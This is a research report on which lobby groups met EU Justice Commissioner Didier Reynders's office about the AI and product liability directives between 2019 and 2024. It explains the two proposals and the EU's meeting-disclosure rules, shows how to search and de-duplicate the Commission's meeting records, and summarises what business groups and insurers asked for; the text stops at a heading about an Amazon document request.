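# The published meetings of Justice Commissioner Didier Reynders on AI liability, 2019–2024

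## The two liability proposals and the Commission's list of meetings

Didier Reynders, a Belgian liberal politician, was the European Commissioner for Justice from 1 December 2019 to 30 November 2024. The European Commission is the executive of the European Union (EU), and nearly all EU laws must start as Commission proposals. Companies and campaigners therefore try to meet the commissioner responsible for a future law that affects them, and since December 2014 commissioners have had to publish such meetings. Reynders's list covers his own meetings and those of his cabinet, a commissioner's personal team of political advisers. It is a natural place to start looking for the groups that lobbied his office about liability for artificial intelligence (AI), meaning who pays when an AI system causes harm.

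The European Commission's archived page *Didier Reynders* lists the rule of law, judicial cooperation, consumer protection and enforcement of the EU's data protection law among the commissioner's duties, along with contributing to legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI. Visitors met him about all of these subjects.

Two episodes complicate the list further. In September 2023 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also gave Reynders the competition portfolio, because Margrethe Vestager had stepped aside to seek the presidency of the European Investment Bank. He held it until late that year. Large companies had another reason to meet him in those months, so a technology firm's name in an entry from that autumn is weak evidence of lobbying on liability unless the subject line mentions liability. From 15 April to 25 June 2024, Reynders took leave to run unsuccessfully for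 Secretary General of the Council of Europe. Commissioner Věra Jourová ran the justice portfolio in his absence, so any meetings she held on justice matters in those ten weeks belong to her list.

### The AI Liability Directive

On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives as a package. A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its own national law, a step known as transposition. Both proposals dealt with compensation after harm has happened. Rules to prevent harm were part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which was still under negotiation.

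The AI Liability Directive (AILD) concerned claims based on fault, in which the injured person has to show the damage, a negligent or deliberate wrong by the person sued, and a causal link between the two. According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) on the AILD, this can be excessively difficult or even impossible when a system is complex, opaque and autonomous. A victim can often prove that the system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the injury. It is harder to prove that someone's mistake led to that output or failure, because the victim cannot inspect the software.

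The European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022) contained two remedies. Under Article 3, a national court could order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it. High-risk systems are those on which the AI Act places heavier duties, and "user" there usually means the business running the system. A person who had not yet sued could also ask for an order, but only after requesting the evidence directly and being refused, and only with enough facts to make a claim plausible. Courts had to limit disclosure to what was necessary and proportionate, and to weigh the protection of trade secrets. If a defendant defied an order, the court would presume the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove, unless the defendant could show otherwise.

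Article 4 dealt with the missing link itself. A court would presume that the defendant's fault had led to the system's output if three conditions held:

- the claimant had proved the fault, or the court had presumed it under Article 3, and the fault was a breach of a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred;
- it was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output;
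- the claimant had proved that the output, or the lack of one, gave rise to the damage.

Suppose a cleaning company runs an AI-controlled robot that counts as high-risk in a shopping centre. The manufacturer's instructions restrict it to areas closed to the public, but the company runs it among shoppers, and it fails to stop and breaks a woman's ankle. She asks for the robot's logs and the company refuses, so she sues and the court orders the company to hand them over. If the logs, or the company's continued refusal, establish that it ignored the instructions, she still has to prove that the robot's failure to stop broke her ankle. The court also has to find it reasonably likely that running the robot outside its permitted area influenced that failure. The court then presumes that the company's fault caused the failure, so she does not have to explain what happened inside the control software.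 The company can rebut the presumption by showing that its mistake could not have caused the accident. The presumption would not apply if the company's only fault were failing to file a document with an authority.

The proposal limited the presumption. For a high-risk system, it did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link without it. For any other AI system, it applied only if the court found that link excessively difficult for the claimant to prove. It mostly did not cover private individuals using AI at home. Nor did it mostly cover cases in which the system only gave advice and a human made the decision, since the victim can then trace the damage to a person in the ordinary way.

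This was much less than the Commission had once considered. The European Commission's *Adapting liability rules to the digital age and circular economy* (2021), an early outline dated 30 June, included options for a full reversal of the burden of proof and for strict liability (liability without fault) for everyone who operates an AI system. The European Parliament had asked in October 2020 for strict liability for operators of high-risk systems. The Commission instead chose the rebuttable presumption as the "least interventionist tool" and deferred strict liability and compulsory insurance to a review five years after transposition. Lobbyists who met the cabinet in 2021 were therefore arguing over a much wider set of options than those who came after the proposal was published, although Parliament could still have reopened the matter. The Commission's public consultation ran from 18 October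 2021 to 10 January 2022, while the wider options were still open.

### The Product Liability Directive

The other proposal replaced the 1985 Product Liability Directive (PLD). Under the PLD, a producer pays for damage from a defective product whether or not it was careless. The injured person has to prove only the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. But the PLD was written for ordinary goods. It was unclear whether software counted as a product, proof was hard in technically complex cases, and nobody could recover property damage worth less than 500 euros.

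The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2022) made clear that AI systems and goods containing AI are "products". Software companies could be liable as well as hardware makers, and so could providers of digital services that a product depends on, such as navigation in a self-driving car. Manufacturers would also be liable for changes they made to a product after sale, including those caused by software updates or machine learning. The proposal would ease the burden of proof in complex cases and ensure that victims could always sue a business in the EU, even when the manufacturer was abroad.

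The two laws were meant to cover different claims. Only individuals can claim under the PLD, mainly from producers, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or lost or corrupted data. The AILD would have helped any victim, including companies, to claim against users of AI as well as its makers, for any kind of damage that national law recognises. Someone who is refused a job because of discriminatory hiring software gets nothing under the PLD, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) on that directive, but could have used the AILD to support a claim under national law.

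### Who was in charge of each file

For a search of the meeting list, how the Commission divided the work matters more than the legal detail. The 2021 outline treated the two reforms as a single initiative but named two lead departments. DG JUST, the Directorate-General for Justice and Consumers, led on liability for AI and worked under Reynders. DG GROW, the department for the internal market and industry, led on product liability and worked under Thierry Breton, Commissioner for the Internal Market until September 2024.

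A company worried about the AILD therefore had every reason to ask for a meeting with Reynders's cabinet, while one worried about the PLD would more naturally have gone to Breton's, and the meeting would appear in Breton's list. But Reynders was also the commissioner for consumers, whom the PLD protects, and he spoke for the whole package when it came out. EUbusiness' *New EU product liability rules to cover AI* (2022) quotes him as saying that drones and AI-run deliveries would work only if consumers "feel safe and protected". In the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, the same working party on civil law handled both proposals. Reynders's list can therefore be expected to include some PLD entries, but their number does not measure the lobbying on that directive, and a company missing from his list may still appear in Breton's.

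### What became of the proposals

The PLD became law as Directive 2024/2853. Parliament approved it on 12 March 2024, and *Liability for defective products*, the European Parliament's summary of the text, gives the vote as 543 to 6 with 58 abstentions. According to EUR-Lex's official record, *Procedure 2022/0302/COD*, the Council approved it on 10 October, and it was signed on 23 October and published on 18 November 2024. It entered into force on 8 December 2024, a week after Reynders left office. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose it. It covers products that reach the market after that date, while the 1985 rules continue to govern older ones. In May 2026, *The New EU Product Liability Reform*, by the lawyers Michot and Kristensen (2026), still described national transposition as pending. The final text covers software and AI systems, except free and open-source software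 supplied outside any commercial activity, and adds medically recognised psychological harm to the losses a victim can claim.

The AILD, by contrast, was never adopted. Parliament and the governments had set it aside until the AI Act was finished. In July 2024 the Commission sent them a version adapted to the act's final wording, and work resumed. The Council of the EU's *AI Liability Directive* (2024) reproduces that version. But in February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its work programme for the year, for reasons still in dispute. The European Parliament's page tracking the file, *AI liability directive*, records the formal withdrawal in October 2025.

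Michael McGrath had taken over the justice portfolio from Reynders by the time of the withdrawal announcement. Reynders's list therefore does not cover any lobbying of the justice commissioner in the ten weeks before it.

### What commissioners had to publish

Two sets of rules governed the list throughout his term. The older is the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 25 November 2014* (2014), usually cited as Decision 2014/839. It obliges commissioners to publish all meetings that they or members of their cabinet hold with outside organisations or self-employed individuals on EU policy. Each entry must give the date, the place, the name of the commissioner or cabinet member, the name of the organisation or individual, and the subject. Commissioners must publish the entry on their website in a standard format within two weeks of the meeting. Entries normally leave out the names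 of the people who represented an organisation, because these can be published only with their consent.

Much depends on the word "meeting", which the decision defines as a bilateral encounter that one side has organised in order to discuss policy. Spontaneous encounters do not count, nor do purely private or social ones. Encounters within a formal administrative procedure under the commissioner's direct responsibility are exempt as well, which probably kept much of the casework on mergers and cartels out of the list during Reynders's autumn in charge of competition. Some counterparts are exempt whatever the subject:

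- other EU institutions, national, regional and local authorities, foreign governments and international organisations;
- political parties;
- employers' organisations and trade unions, when they meet the Commission in the formal EU social dialogue;
- churches and philosophical organisations, in the dialogue that the EU treaties provide for.

A meeting with an employers' federation about AI liability belonged on the list if it took place outside the social dialogue. The Commission may also withhold an entry to protect interests such as a person's privacy, sensitive commercial information and court proceedings.

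Rank also limits which meetings were published. Under a parallel decision, directors-general, who head the Commission's departments, publish their own meetings. In Reynders's time, the staff below them, who drafted the proposals, had no such duty under these decisions. This is a serious gap because, in the AILD proposal, the Commission describes "bilateral discussions with companies and various organisations" as part of its consultation, and nobody had to publish these unless a director-general or someone from a cabinet took part. The Commission adopted stricter rules in December 2024, too late to affect Reynders's entries.

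Agence Europe's *Decisions on increasing meetings transparency* (2014) reported at the outset that the Commission planned no mechanism for checking the disclosures. Frans Timmermans, then the Commission's first vice-president, put the responsibility on the commissioners collectively, who would have to justify any lapse to the press or Parliament, according to Agence Europe's *Commissioners asked to disclose meetings with lobbyists* (2014).

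The second set of rules is the Code of Conduct for commissioners, which the European Commission (2018) adopted in January 2018. Article 7 repeats the duty to publish and adds that commissioners and their cabinets may meet organisations and self-employed individuals within the Transparency Register's scope only if they are registered. Access Info's *Decision-Making Transparency* dates the policy of refusing unregistered lobbyists to 1 December 2014, more than three years before the Code.

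The Transparency Register and the Commission's list of meetings are separate records. The register is the EU's public register of lobby organisations, officially called "interest representatives", which include companies, trade associations and NGOs. The organisations supply their own entries, on matters such as their aims and lobbying spending. An organisation can be registered for years without meeting a commissioner. The meeting list comes from the Commission and records individual meetings. On the website LobbyFacts, an organisation's data card shows both its register entry and its published Commission meetings.

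Neither source records what participants said at the meetings. To see minutes, briefings or emails, a member of the public has to file a request under Regulation 1049/2001, the law on public access to documents held by the EU institutions.

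## How to find the liability meetings in the list

Reynders's list is a small part of the Commission's record of lobby meetings. In *Who has been lobbying the European Commission*, an analysis for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, Kergueno (2022) counted 14,397 lobby meetings held by commissioners, cabinets and directors-general from the start of the term in 2019 to 13 July 2022. The previous Commission, under Jean-Claude Juncker, held 27,090 in its full term. *Commission* (2024), a Table.Briefings news analysis dated 9 December, gives 15,692 meetings for the whole of 2019–2024, excluding those of directors-general.

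These totals for the 2019–2024 term are hard to reconcile. Excluding the 1,767 meetings that directors-general attended, Kergueno's count includes at least 12,630 meetings in the first two years and seven months. That would leave only about 3,000 for the rest of the term, an unlikely drop. The two counts probably treat repeated rows differently, so it is safer to quote each with its date than to combine them.

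### Choosing a source

The Commission's pages are best for checking the exact wording of an entry. The Commission keeps separate lists for commissioners with their cabinets, for departments and for executive agencies, so a search of Reynders's list will never return a meeting with the head of DG JUST. The Commission has archived his page and no longer updates it, but the page's transparency section still covers the meetings. According to the page, a link that leads out of the archive can be opened by copying its address into a browser and deleting the archive part.

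The downloadable data are better for a complete count. According to the European Commission's *Data Protection Notice* on these records, the public can download the lists as XML or Excel files from the EU's open data portal, data.europa.eu. In a spreadsheet, a researcher can sort the rows, mark the ones to discard and show others how they reached the final number.

Transparency International EU's database, Integrity Watch EU, uses the same open data and needs no download. Its *Commission Meetings* table lets users select a Commission term and sort the meetings, with columns for date, host, portfolio, subject and organisation. It is the quickest way to find which organisations met a particular commissioner.

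A LobbyFacts data card lists one organisation's meetings across the whole Commission and names the officials who attended. It can show whom a company met instead of Reynders, but the reader has to know already which organisation to look up.

Cards also go out of date. One old copy of LobbyFacts' *Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)* has financial data for 2018 and a total of 49 meetings, so anyone relying on it could miss most of Reynders's term. Since January 2025, cards have included meetings with managers below the rank of director-general, so newer totals are not comparable with older ones.

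The European Commission's *Calendar items (2019-2024)* (2024) offers a download of everything in the commissioners' calendars for the term. It can help confirm meetings that Reynders attended himself, but not those his advisers held without him.

A sensible order is to start with the dataset or Integrity Watch, which cover every organisation, and then open the LobbyFacts card of each one that looks relevant.

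### Filtering and removing repeated rows

Readers can filter the list by host (Reynders and his cabinet) and keep every row, regardless of who attended. A filter on Reynders's own name would miss most of the meetings for some companies. LobbyFacts' *Microsoft Corporation* lists six meetings with his office, and he attended only two of them.

Searching by host is more reliable than searching by portfolio, because portfolios are sometimes missing or wrong. In LobbyFacts' *BUSINESSEUROPE*, the card of a large employers' federation, cabinet meetings have no portfolio from 29 November 2023 onwards, so a search for "Justice" would miss the last year of the term. LobbyFacts' *ITI*, the card of the Information Technology Industry Council, a Washington-based trade association, lists Commissioner Phil Hogan under agriculture for a March 2020 meeting on "Trade Issues".

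The date filter should run from 1 December 2019 to 30 November 2024. The search should also include Věra Jourová's meetings from the ten weeks in 2024 when she stood in for Reynders during his leave, though some may not concern his files. For example, she met Microsoft on 4 June 2024 about AI, elections and disinformation. She had already met the company about AI in elections that March, before taking over the justice portfolio, so the June meeting was probably unrelated to Reynders's files.

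Next, remove the duplicates. LobbyFacts has warned since July 2024 that some meetings appear twice, apparently because the Commission changes a detail after publication and the site then stores the changed entry as a new meeting. Almost any detail can differ:

- **Place and portfolio.** ITI's meeting with Hogan on 5 March 2020 fills four rows: two give the place as "Ireland" and two as "Dublin", and one of each pair lacks a portfolio.
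- **Subject.** BusinessEurope has two rows for 19 December 2022 with the same member of Thierry Breton's cabinet. One has the subject "will follow" and the other names the energy crisis and the EU's response to an American subsidy law.
- **Date.** BusinessEurope's meeting with the head of DG JUST appears under both 26 and 27 June 2022, with identical subjects. The 26th was a Sunday, so the later date is more likely to be right.

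Two rows probably record the same meeting if the organisation, the host and the officials match, the dates are at most a day apart, and the subjects agree or one is a placeholder. The row with the most specific subject is the one to keep. But it is possible to delete too many rows. ITI had three separate meetings on 28 January 2020, each with a different cabinet. BusinessEurope also seems to have had two separate meetings on 5 July 2022, with different members of Valdis Dombrovskis's cabinet about different trade questions.

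Duplicate rows can inflate the totals substantially. ITI's card gives 61 meetings, but at least eight rows are duplicates, which leaves at most 53 distinct meetings.

### Sorting by subject

Each remaining entry goes into the first of these groups that fits:

1. **Liability:** the subject names AI liability, product liability or either directive.
2. **AI only:** it names AI but not liability.
3. **Related matter:** it names something close to liability, such as product safety or collective redress (court action on behalf of many consumers).
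4. **None of these.**

A keyword search for terms such as "liability", "PLD", "AILD" and the French "responsabilité" is a reasonable start, but it can miss meetings because officials type the subject lines by hand and sometimes misspell words. Microsoft's card, for example, includes a meeting on "Disinfromation". Finding every liability meeting requires reading every subject line.

Some subject lines are too general to show whether a meeting covered liability. Du Chatinier's public request for Commission papers, *Meetings Cabinet Reynders with Amazon 2020-2023*, cites a meeting whose subject was "General presentation of activities on the group". That meeting belongs under "none of these", although liability may have come up.

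An entry that mentions only AI is worth following up, but a researcher needs further evidence, such as minutes, a briefing or the organisation's own account of the meeting, before counting it as lobbying on liability. Reynders was responsible for the AILD, but his duties also included data protection and the ethical side of AI legislation, and the AI Act was under negotiation for much of his term. A company could therefore have discussed AI with his cabinet without mentioning compensation. This is even more likely for meetings in mid-2023, when the AILD was on hold and the AI Act was more urgent.

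The names of the officials at a meeting sometimes help show whether it covered liability. The European Commission's *Didier Reynders' team* lists who handled what in the cabinet at the end of the term. Bruno Gencarelli handled AI and data protection, Ludovic Pierre civil justice, and Lucie Rousselle consumer policy. No one's brief mentions liability, but the AILD was about claims in civil courts, so Pierre's presence at a meeting on "AI" would weakly suggest that liability was on the agenda. The page is less useful for earlier meetings because the team changed during the term.

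### Two cards worked through

Reynders's office had six published meetings with Microsoft and two with ITI. None of the eight meeting subjects mentions AI liability, though both organisations were obvious candidates to lobby on it.

| Date | Organisation | Subject | Attended for Reynders's office | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2020 | Microsoft | E-evidence, AI | Reynders, Busa, Perignon | AI only |
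| 3 March 2020 | ITI | Presentation of ITI; privacy and data protection | Reynders, Busa | None |
| 3 December 2021 | Microsoft | Data protection and safe data transfers | Busa, Tuts | None |
| 26 April 2022 | ITI | Data transfer | Reynders, Busa | None |
| 16 June 2022 | Microsoft | Data protection and privacy; war crimes in Ukraine | Busa, Tuts | None |
| 7 July 2022 | Microsoft | Ukraine and war crimes | Reynders, Busa | None |
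| 24 May 2023 | Microsoft | Data protection and AI | Busa, Tuts | AI only |
| 2 August 2023 | Microsoft | Artificial intelligence | Busa | AI only |

AI appears in the listed subjects of three Microsoft meetings. The first, in January 2020, also covered e-evidence, the EU's plan for police access to electronic data held in other countries. It took place almost a year and a half before the Commission published its outline of the liability reform. The other two took place during the pause in work on the AILD. Lucrezia Busa attended all eight meetings, on subjects from data transfers to war crimes, so readers can infer little about a meeting's subject from Busa's name in the entry.

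The word "liability" occurs once among the 221 meetings on Microsoft's card. On 25 September 2020 the company met Salla Saastamoinen, whom the card lists as director-general of DG JUST, to discuss data protection, misinformation and commercial scams, and "AI and AI liability". DG JUST would lead on the AILD, and it published its outline nine months after the meeting. The meeting is not in Reynders's list because it was with the department. The entry does not show how much of the conversation was about liability.

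ITI's card has a similar gap. The association met a member of Breton's cabinet, Maurits-Jan Prinz, about the "Product liability directive" on 16 September 2022, twelve days before the Commission published the two proposals. The meeting appears in three rows. Two mention the directive, with the meeting listed as a "Videoconference" in one and "virtual" in the other, while the third says only "(will follow)". Counting each row as a separate meeting would wrongly give two meetings on liability and one on an unknown subject.

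A search of Reynders's list alone would therefore find no liability meetings for either organisation, though both had at least one elsewhere. The search also has to cover Breton's cabinet and the directors-general of DG JUST and DG GROW, the department that led on product liability. It should include the trade associations a company belongs to as well. Microsoft's card lists BusinessEurope and DigitalEurope among its affiliations, and a meeting that one of them held alone would not appear on it.

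The Transparency Register can suggest names to look up, but an organisation's stated interests don't prove that it had a meeting. In its register entry, the German software company SAP named both liability directives among the EU laws it was trying to influence. Yet an April 2024 copy of LobbyFacts' *SAP* page lists no meetings with Reynders's office, and none of the meetings it does list has a subject that mentions liability.

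### Identifying the other participants

When a meeting had several outside participants, its LobbyFacts entry has the heading "Other Lobbyists", sometimes followed by a full list. For example, SAP's entry for a January 2023 meeting with Commissioner Mairead McGuinness names 18 other participants. Saved copies of the cards often show the heading without the names.

Readers can often recover the missing names because each participant has its own row for the same meeting. ITI's entry for 29 January 2016 records a meeting in Brussels on "Safe Harbour", an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, with two members of Cecilia Malmström's cabinet, Nele Eichhorn and Maria Asenius. SAP's card on LobbyFacts has a row with the same date, place, subject and officials, so SAP was evidently one of the unnamed participants. The same comparison shows SAP and Microsoft at a meeting on electronic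 privacy with Andrus Ansip's cabinet on 30 March 2017.

All the details need to match, since one cabinet can hold several meetings in a day. The exception is a meeting with two hosts, who may each describe it differently. For example, SAP's card lists a round table on digital skills on 19 July 2021 twice, once under Breton and once under Nicolas Schmit. The subject lines differ, but 11 of the 12 other participants named in each entry are the same. Any joint meeting that Reynders and Breton held on the liability package could appear twice in this way.

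Two of the meetings in the worked examples had other participants. Microsoft met Reynders's cabinet about AI on 2 August 2023, and ITI met Breton's cabinet about product liability. BusinessEurope and SAP have no row matching either meeting, and Microsoft and ITI have none matching each other's. Filtering the full dataset by host and date should show every organisation at a meeting at once, which would be faster than opening more cards one by one.

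## Which groups met Reynders's office, and what they wanted on liability

The search found no meeting between Reynders's office and a lobby group whose published subject mentions AI liability, product liability or either directive. It found 21 meetings with six organisations, all companies or business associations. Microsoft and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) account for eight. The other 13 are listed here under the same subject groups as before.

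| Date | Organisation | Type | Attended for the Commission | Subject as published (shortened where long) | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2020 | BusinessEurope | Employers' federation | Perignon | Initiatives in company law, corporate governance and consumers | None |
| 6 October 2020 | BusinessEurope | Employers' federation | Busa | Data protection and international data transfers | None |
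| 7 October 2020 | BusinessEurope | Employers' federation | Reynders, Busa | Artificial intelligence, data protection, sustainable corporate governance | AI only |
| 19 November 2020 | BusinessEurope | Employers' federation | Busa, Tuts | Sustainable corporate governance, due diligence, European Consumer Agenda | None |
| 29 June 2021 | Deutsche Telekom | Company | Reynders, Busa | GDPR, sustainable corporate governance | None |
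| 19 October 2022 | Google | Company | Busa | Not known | Not known |
| 25 October 2022 | Google | Company | Reynders, Busa | Not known | Not known |
| 6 March 2023 | Google | Company | Reynders, Busa | Not known | Not known |
| 19 April 2023 | Assuralia | Insurers' association | Perignon | Consumer protection and the retail investment strategy | None |
| 25 May 2023 | BusinessEurope | Employers' federation | Reynders, Busa | Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive | None |
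| 26 October 2023 | BusinessEurope | Employers' federation | Busa, Tuts | Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive | None |
| 28 November 2023 | Google | Company | Reynders, Busa, Giardino-Karlinger, Piergiovanni | Not known | Not known |
| 9 April 2024 | Google | Company | Busa | Not known | Not known |

BusinessEurope's LobbyFacts page lists its six meetings. The entries for the German telecoms company and the Belgian insurers come from the LobbyFacts pages *Deutsche Telekom* and *Assuralia beroepsvereniging van verzekeringsondernemingen*.

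Google's five known meetings appear in requests for Commission papers filed on the public website AsktheEU. A journalist at the investigative outlet Follow the Money filed three: van Vucht's *Google meeting 2022-10-19*, *Meeting Google 2022-10-25* (2024) and *Google meeting 2023-03-06* (2024). The German campaign group LobbyControl filed the other two, Schenk's *2023 11 28 meeting with Google* and AsktheEU's *2024-04-09 Google Meeting* (2024). Google may have had other meetings. Each request gives the date and the officials but not the subject, so any of the five could have covered liability.

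The two meetings in October 2022 seem the most likely to have covered liability, because they took place three to four weeks after the Commission published the liability proposals. But they may also have been about data transfers, since on 7 October President Biden had signed an order meant to make it easier to send personal data from the EU to the United States. Data transfers were also Reynders's responsibility and mattered a great deal to Google. The November 2023 meeting was more likely about competition. Reynders was in charge of competition policy at the time, and Microsoft's LobbyFacts entry lists both Liliane Giardino-Karlinger and Michele Piergiovanni as members of Vestager's cabinet that April.

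The dates of other meetings can also mislead. Deutsche Telekom met Reynders on 29 June 2021, a day before the date on the Commission's outline of the liability reform, but the published subject is data protection and corporate governance. BusinessEurope's two meetings in 2023 were about a law on companies' responsibility for human-rights and environmental harm in their supply chains. That law has its own civil liability rules, so any mention of "liability" in the minutes of those meetings would not necessarily concern AI.

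### Which records cover the whole term

The 21 meetings are a partial count. For several of the groups you would most expect to see, the available record cannot show whether they met Reynders's office.

| Organisation | Record | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| BusinessEurope, Deutsche Telekom, Microsoft, ITI | LobbyFacts cards with meetings listed | The whole term |
| Assuralia | LobbyFacts card stored in May 2024 | All but the last six months |
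| Google | Five requests for documents | At least five meetings |
| BEUC, the European consumer federation | Old card with 2019 finances | A total of 194 Commission meetings, no list |
| European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups | Old card with 2020 finances | A total of 22, no list |
| Apple | Old card with finances to September 2020 | A total of 71, no list |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) | Old card with 2018 finances | A total of 49, no list |
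| Insurance Europe, the European insurers' federation | Old card with 2020 finances | No list |
| DigitalEurope, a technology trade association | No card found | Nothing |
| AmCham EU, MedTech Europe, Meta, IBM | Not checked | Nothing |

The totals for the two civil-society groups come from the LobbyFacts entries *Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs (BEUC)* and *European Digital Rights (EDRi)*. The old LobbyFacts entries for business groups are *Apple Inc*, *Insurance Europe (Insurance Europe)* and the entry for CCIA. Their totals cover the whole Commission and include meetings from before Reynders took office.

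BEUC represents 45 national consumer organisations, and Reynders was the commissioner for consumers, so BEUC probably met him or his cabinet at least once in five years. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that his office met only business. Filtering the full dataset by host would show whether BEUC and his office met.

*Deep pockets open doors* (Transparency International EU, 2024) reports that business interests accounted for 75% of the Commission's lobby meetings on digital issues under von der Leyen, down from 84% under Juncker. This is only a rough benchmark for Reynders's meetings, because it covers digital policy across the whole Commission, not AI liability specifically. The von der Leyen figure also probably covers only the start of the term, because the text still refers to Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021. Transparency International EU campaigns for tighter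 lobbying rules. Even so, if a quarter of such meetings were with others, a list of 21 business meetings and none with civil society more likely reflects gaps in the search than the meetings Reynders held.

Civil society groups had fewer resources than business groups, but the gap varied widely. BEUC declared lobbying costs of at least €2.5 million for 2019 and about 25 full-time-equivalent lobbyists. EDRi declared between €300,000 and €400,000 for 2020. BusinessEurope declared at least €6 million for 2023 and 31 lobbyists. These are the organisations' own figures for different years, so they allow only a loose comparison.

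### What BusinessEurope asked for

Of the groups with a recorded meeting, BusinessEurope set out the most detailed demands on liability. In its position paper, *Product liability and AI liability directives*, it accepted that the PLD could cover software built into a physical product, such as a car's braking software, but opposed extending it any further, for example to stand-alone apps. Where AI software fell under the PLD, BusinessEurope wanted liability without fault only for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk.

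The federation also wanted compensation limited to material damage. It asked for a narrower definition of "defect", because it feared a broad one would lead courts to presume defects too readily. And it warned against new national procedures that member states had no resources to run.

BusinessEurope's *Product Liability and AI Liability Directives*, in a version submitted to an Irish government consultation, said that courts should order only proportionate disclosure of evidence and should protect trade secrets. It also said that claimants should not be allowed "fishing expeditions", broad demands for documents in the hope of finding something useful. The AILD proposal already put similar limits on disclosure, so the dispute was about whether judges would apply them strictly.

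BusinessEurope also wanted the EU to finish the AI Act before fully implementing the AILD, and to keep AI under fault-based liability. It got the delay but had much less success on the PLD, whose final text covers stand-alone software and medically recognised psychological harm. When negotiators reached a deal on the PLD in December 2023, BusinessEurope's director-general, Markus Beyrer, questioned the need for such an extensive overhaul of a law that was already working. His statement appears in the Bulgarian Industrial Association's *BUSINESSEUROPE REACTS TO THE POLITICAL DEAL ON THE EU PRODUCT LIABILITY DIRECTIVE*.

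BusinessEurope's card lists no meeting during Reynders's term whose subject line mentions liability, whether with his cabinet, Breton's or a director-general.

On 23 October 2023, BusinessEurope and other industry groups published a joint statement against the PLD revision. Three days later, BusinessEurope met two of Reynders's advisers about due diligence, according to LobbyFacts, and on the same day it met Maurits-Jan Prinz of Breton's cabinet about policy for small businesses. Prinz had discussed the PLD with ITI a year earlier. The entries are not evidence that the PLD came up at either meeting, but it easily could have, so both are good candidates for a document request.

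BusinessEurope had other ways to reach officials. Its card lists it as a member of the Commission's Consumer Policy Advisory Group and of an expert subgroup on AI, connected products and product safety. Meetings of such groups would not normally appear in a commissioner's list.

### Insurers and technology companies known from their papers

No record yet shows Insurance Europe meeting Reynders's office. Assuralia, the Belgian insurers' association, had a meeting, but it concerned consumer protection and retail investment. Insurers nevertheless had a direct interest in the reform, because they sell the policies that pay out when a company is found liable.

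Insurance Europe and associations for home appliances, medical imaging and online retail signed the October 2023 statement on the PLD. Insurance Europe's *Product liability directive European industry calls for a major rethink* (2023) reports that the signatories said the revision would upset a long-standing balance between competition, innovation and consumer protection. They published the statement just before the trilogues, the negotiations in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle a final text.

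The insurers wanted the AILD proposal withdrawn. They welcomed its aim of making compensation easier, but argued in Insurance Europe's *Key messages on AILD* that its scope and its relationship to the AI Act and the revised PLD were unclear. They also argued that it would raise compliance costs for businesses and that the uncertainty would discourage new technology.

Insurance Europe's later version, *Updated key messages on AILD*, gave two further reasons to withdraw the AILD. The EU had just adopted a PLD that covers AI, so it should wait to see how that law worked. Withdrawal would also fit the Commission's promise to cut regulation and make European business more competitive. The EU adopted the PLD in October 2024, so this version appeared at the very end of Reynders's term or after it. It could have influenced the decision to withdraw, but it can hardly explain what lobbyists told his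 cabinet in earlier years.

A weakness in the argument for waiting is that the new PLD applies only from December 2026, so evidence of how it worked was still years away when the Commission announced the withdrawal. Even a PLD that worked perfectly would not cover some of the people the AILD was meant to help, such as job applicants rejected by discriminatory software.

Like the insurers, Parliament's internal market committee thought the AILD unnecessary. It called the directive premature and asked the legal affairs committee, which was in charge of the file, to propose rejecting it, according to the European Parliament's page on the directive. But Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, had wanted to continue work on it.

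CCIA, which represents technology companies, raised more practical problems with the PLD on its policy blog, Project DisCo. In the post *Product Liability Directive*, it argued that a software maker's liability should last only as long as the product's intended life, which is much shorter for a game than for an operating system. It also argued that an update should not restart the period in which people can claim, and that a developer should not be liable to users who had failed to install the relevant updates.

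CCIA also wanted any new kinds of harm, such as psychological harm and lost data, to be measurable, so that courts and companies would not be overwhelmed with claims. Its complaint was narrower than BusinessEurope's, because CCIA accepted that software makers would face some liability and tried to limit how long it would last and how much it would cost.

### The argument over the burden of proof

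The groups disagreed most about how much a victim should have to prove. BusinessEurope said the two proposals created a "guilty until proven innocent" situation, despite the Commission's efforts to avoid one.

That criticism is exaggerated for the AILD, which left the claimant with much to prove and let the defendant rebut its presumptions. It fits the PLD somewhat better, since a court could presume in difficult cases that the product was defective.

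BusinessEurope had a stronger argument when it said there was too little evidence to justify easing the burden of proof. The Commission relied partly on its public consultation, which drew 233 responses from 21 member states and from outside the EU, according to its AILD proposal. Most respondents agreed that the burden of proof was a problem and supported EU action. But the consultation collected the opinions of people who chose to answer, so it could not show how many victims of AI had lost claims they should have won.

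Consumer organisations, academic institutions and individual citizens overwhelmingly wanted the EU to ease the burden of proof. They also strongly supported strict liability combined with compulsory insurance, which the Commission postponed. Under strict liability, the woman injured by the cleaning robot would not have had to show that the company had done anything wrong. With the AILD, she would probably still have needed a lawyer and a technical expert.

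Most businesses that responded considered strict liability disproportionate and warned against shifting the burden of proof entirely to the defendant. But they were divided over the milder option of easing the claimant's burden. Small and medium-sized companies supported easing it more than large ones did, perhaps because a small company is more likely to buy an AI system than to build one, and could itself be harmed by it. BusinessEurope's position therefore did not represent all businesses.

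After the withdrawal, civil-society groups wrote to the Commission on 7 April 2025 to ask for new AI liability rules, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews in *Commission should work on new AI Liability rules, civil society groups say*. They sent the letter days before members of Parliament were due to debate the subject with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. Reynders had left office four months earlier, so the letter shows what these groups wanted but doesn't show that they met his cabinet.

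## Checking what was said and what the list leaves out

An entry in Reynders's list describes a meeting in a few words. Anyone can request the related papers, which usually include a briefing that officials wrote before the meeting. They may also include minutes or a short "flash report" written afterwards.

### The request about Amazon

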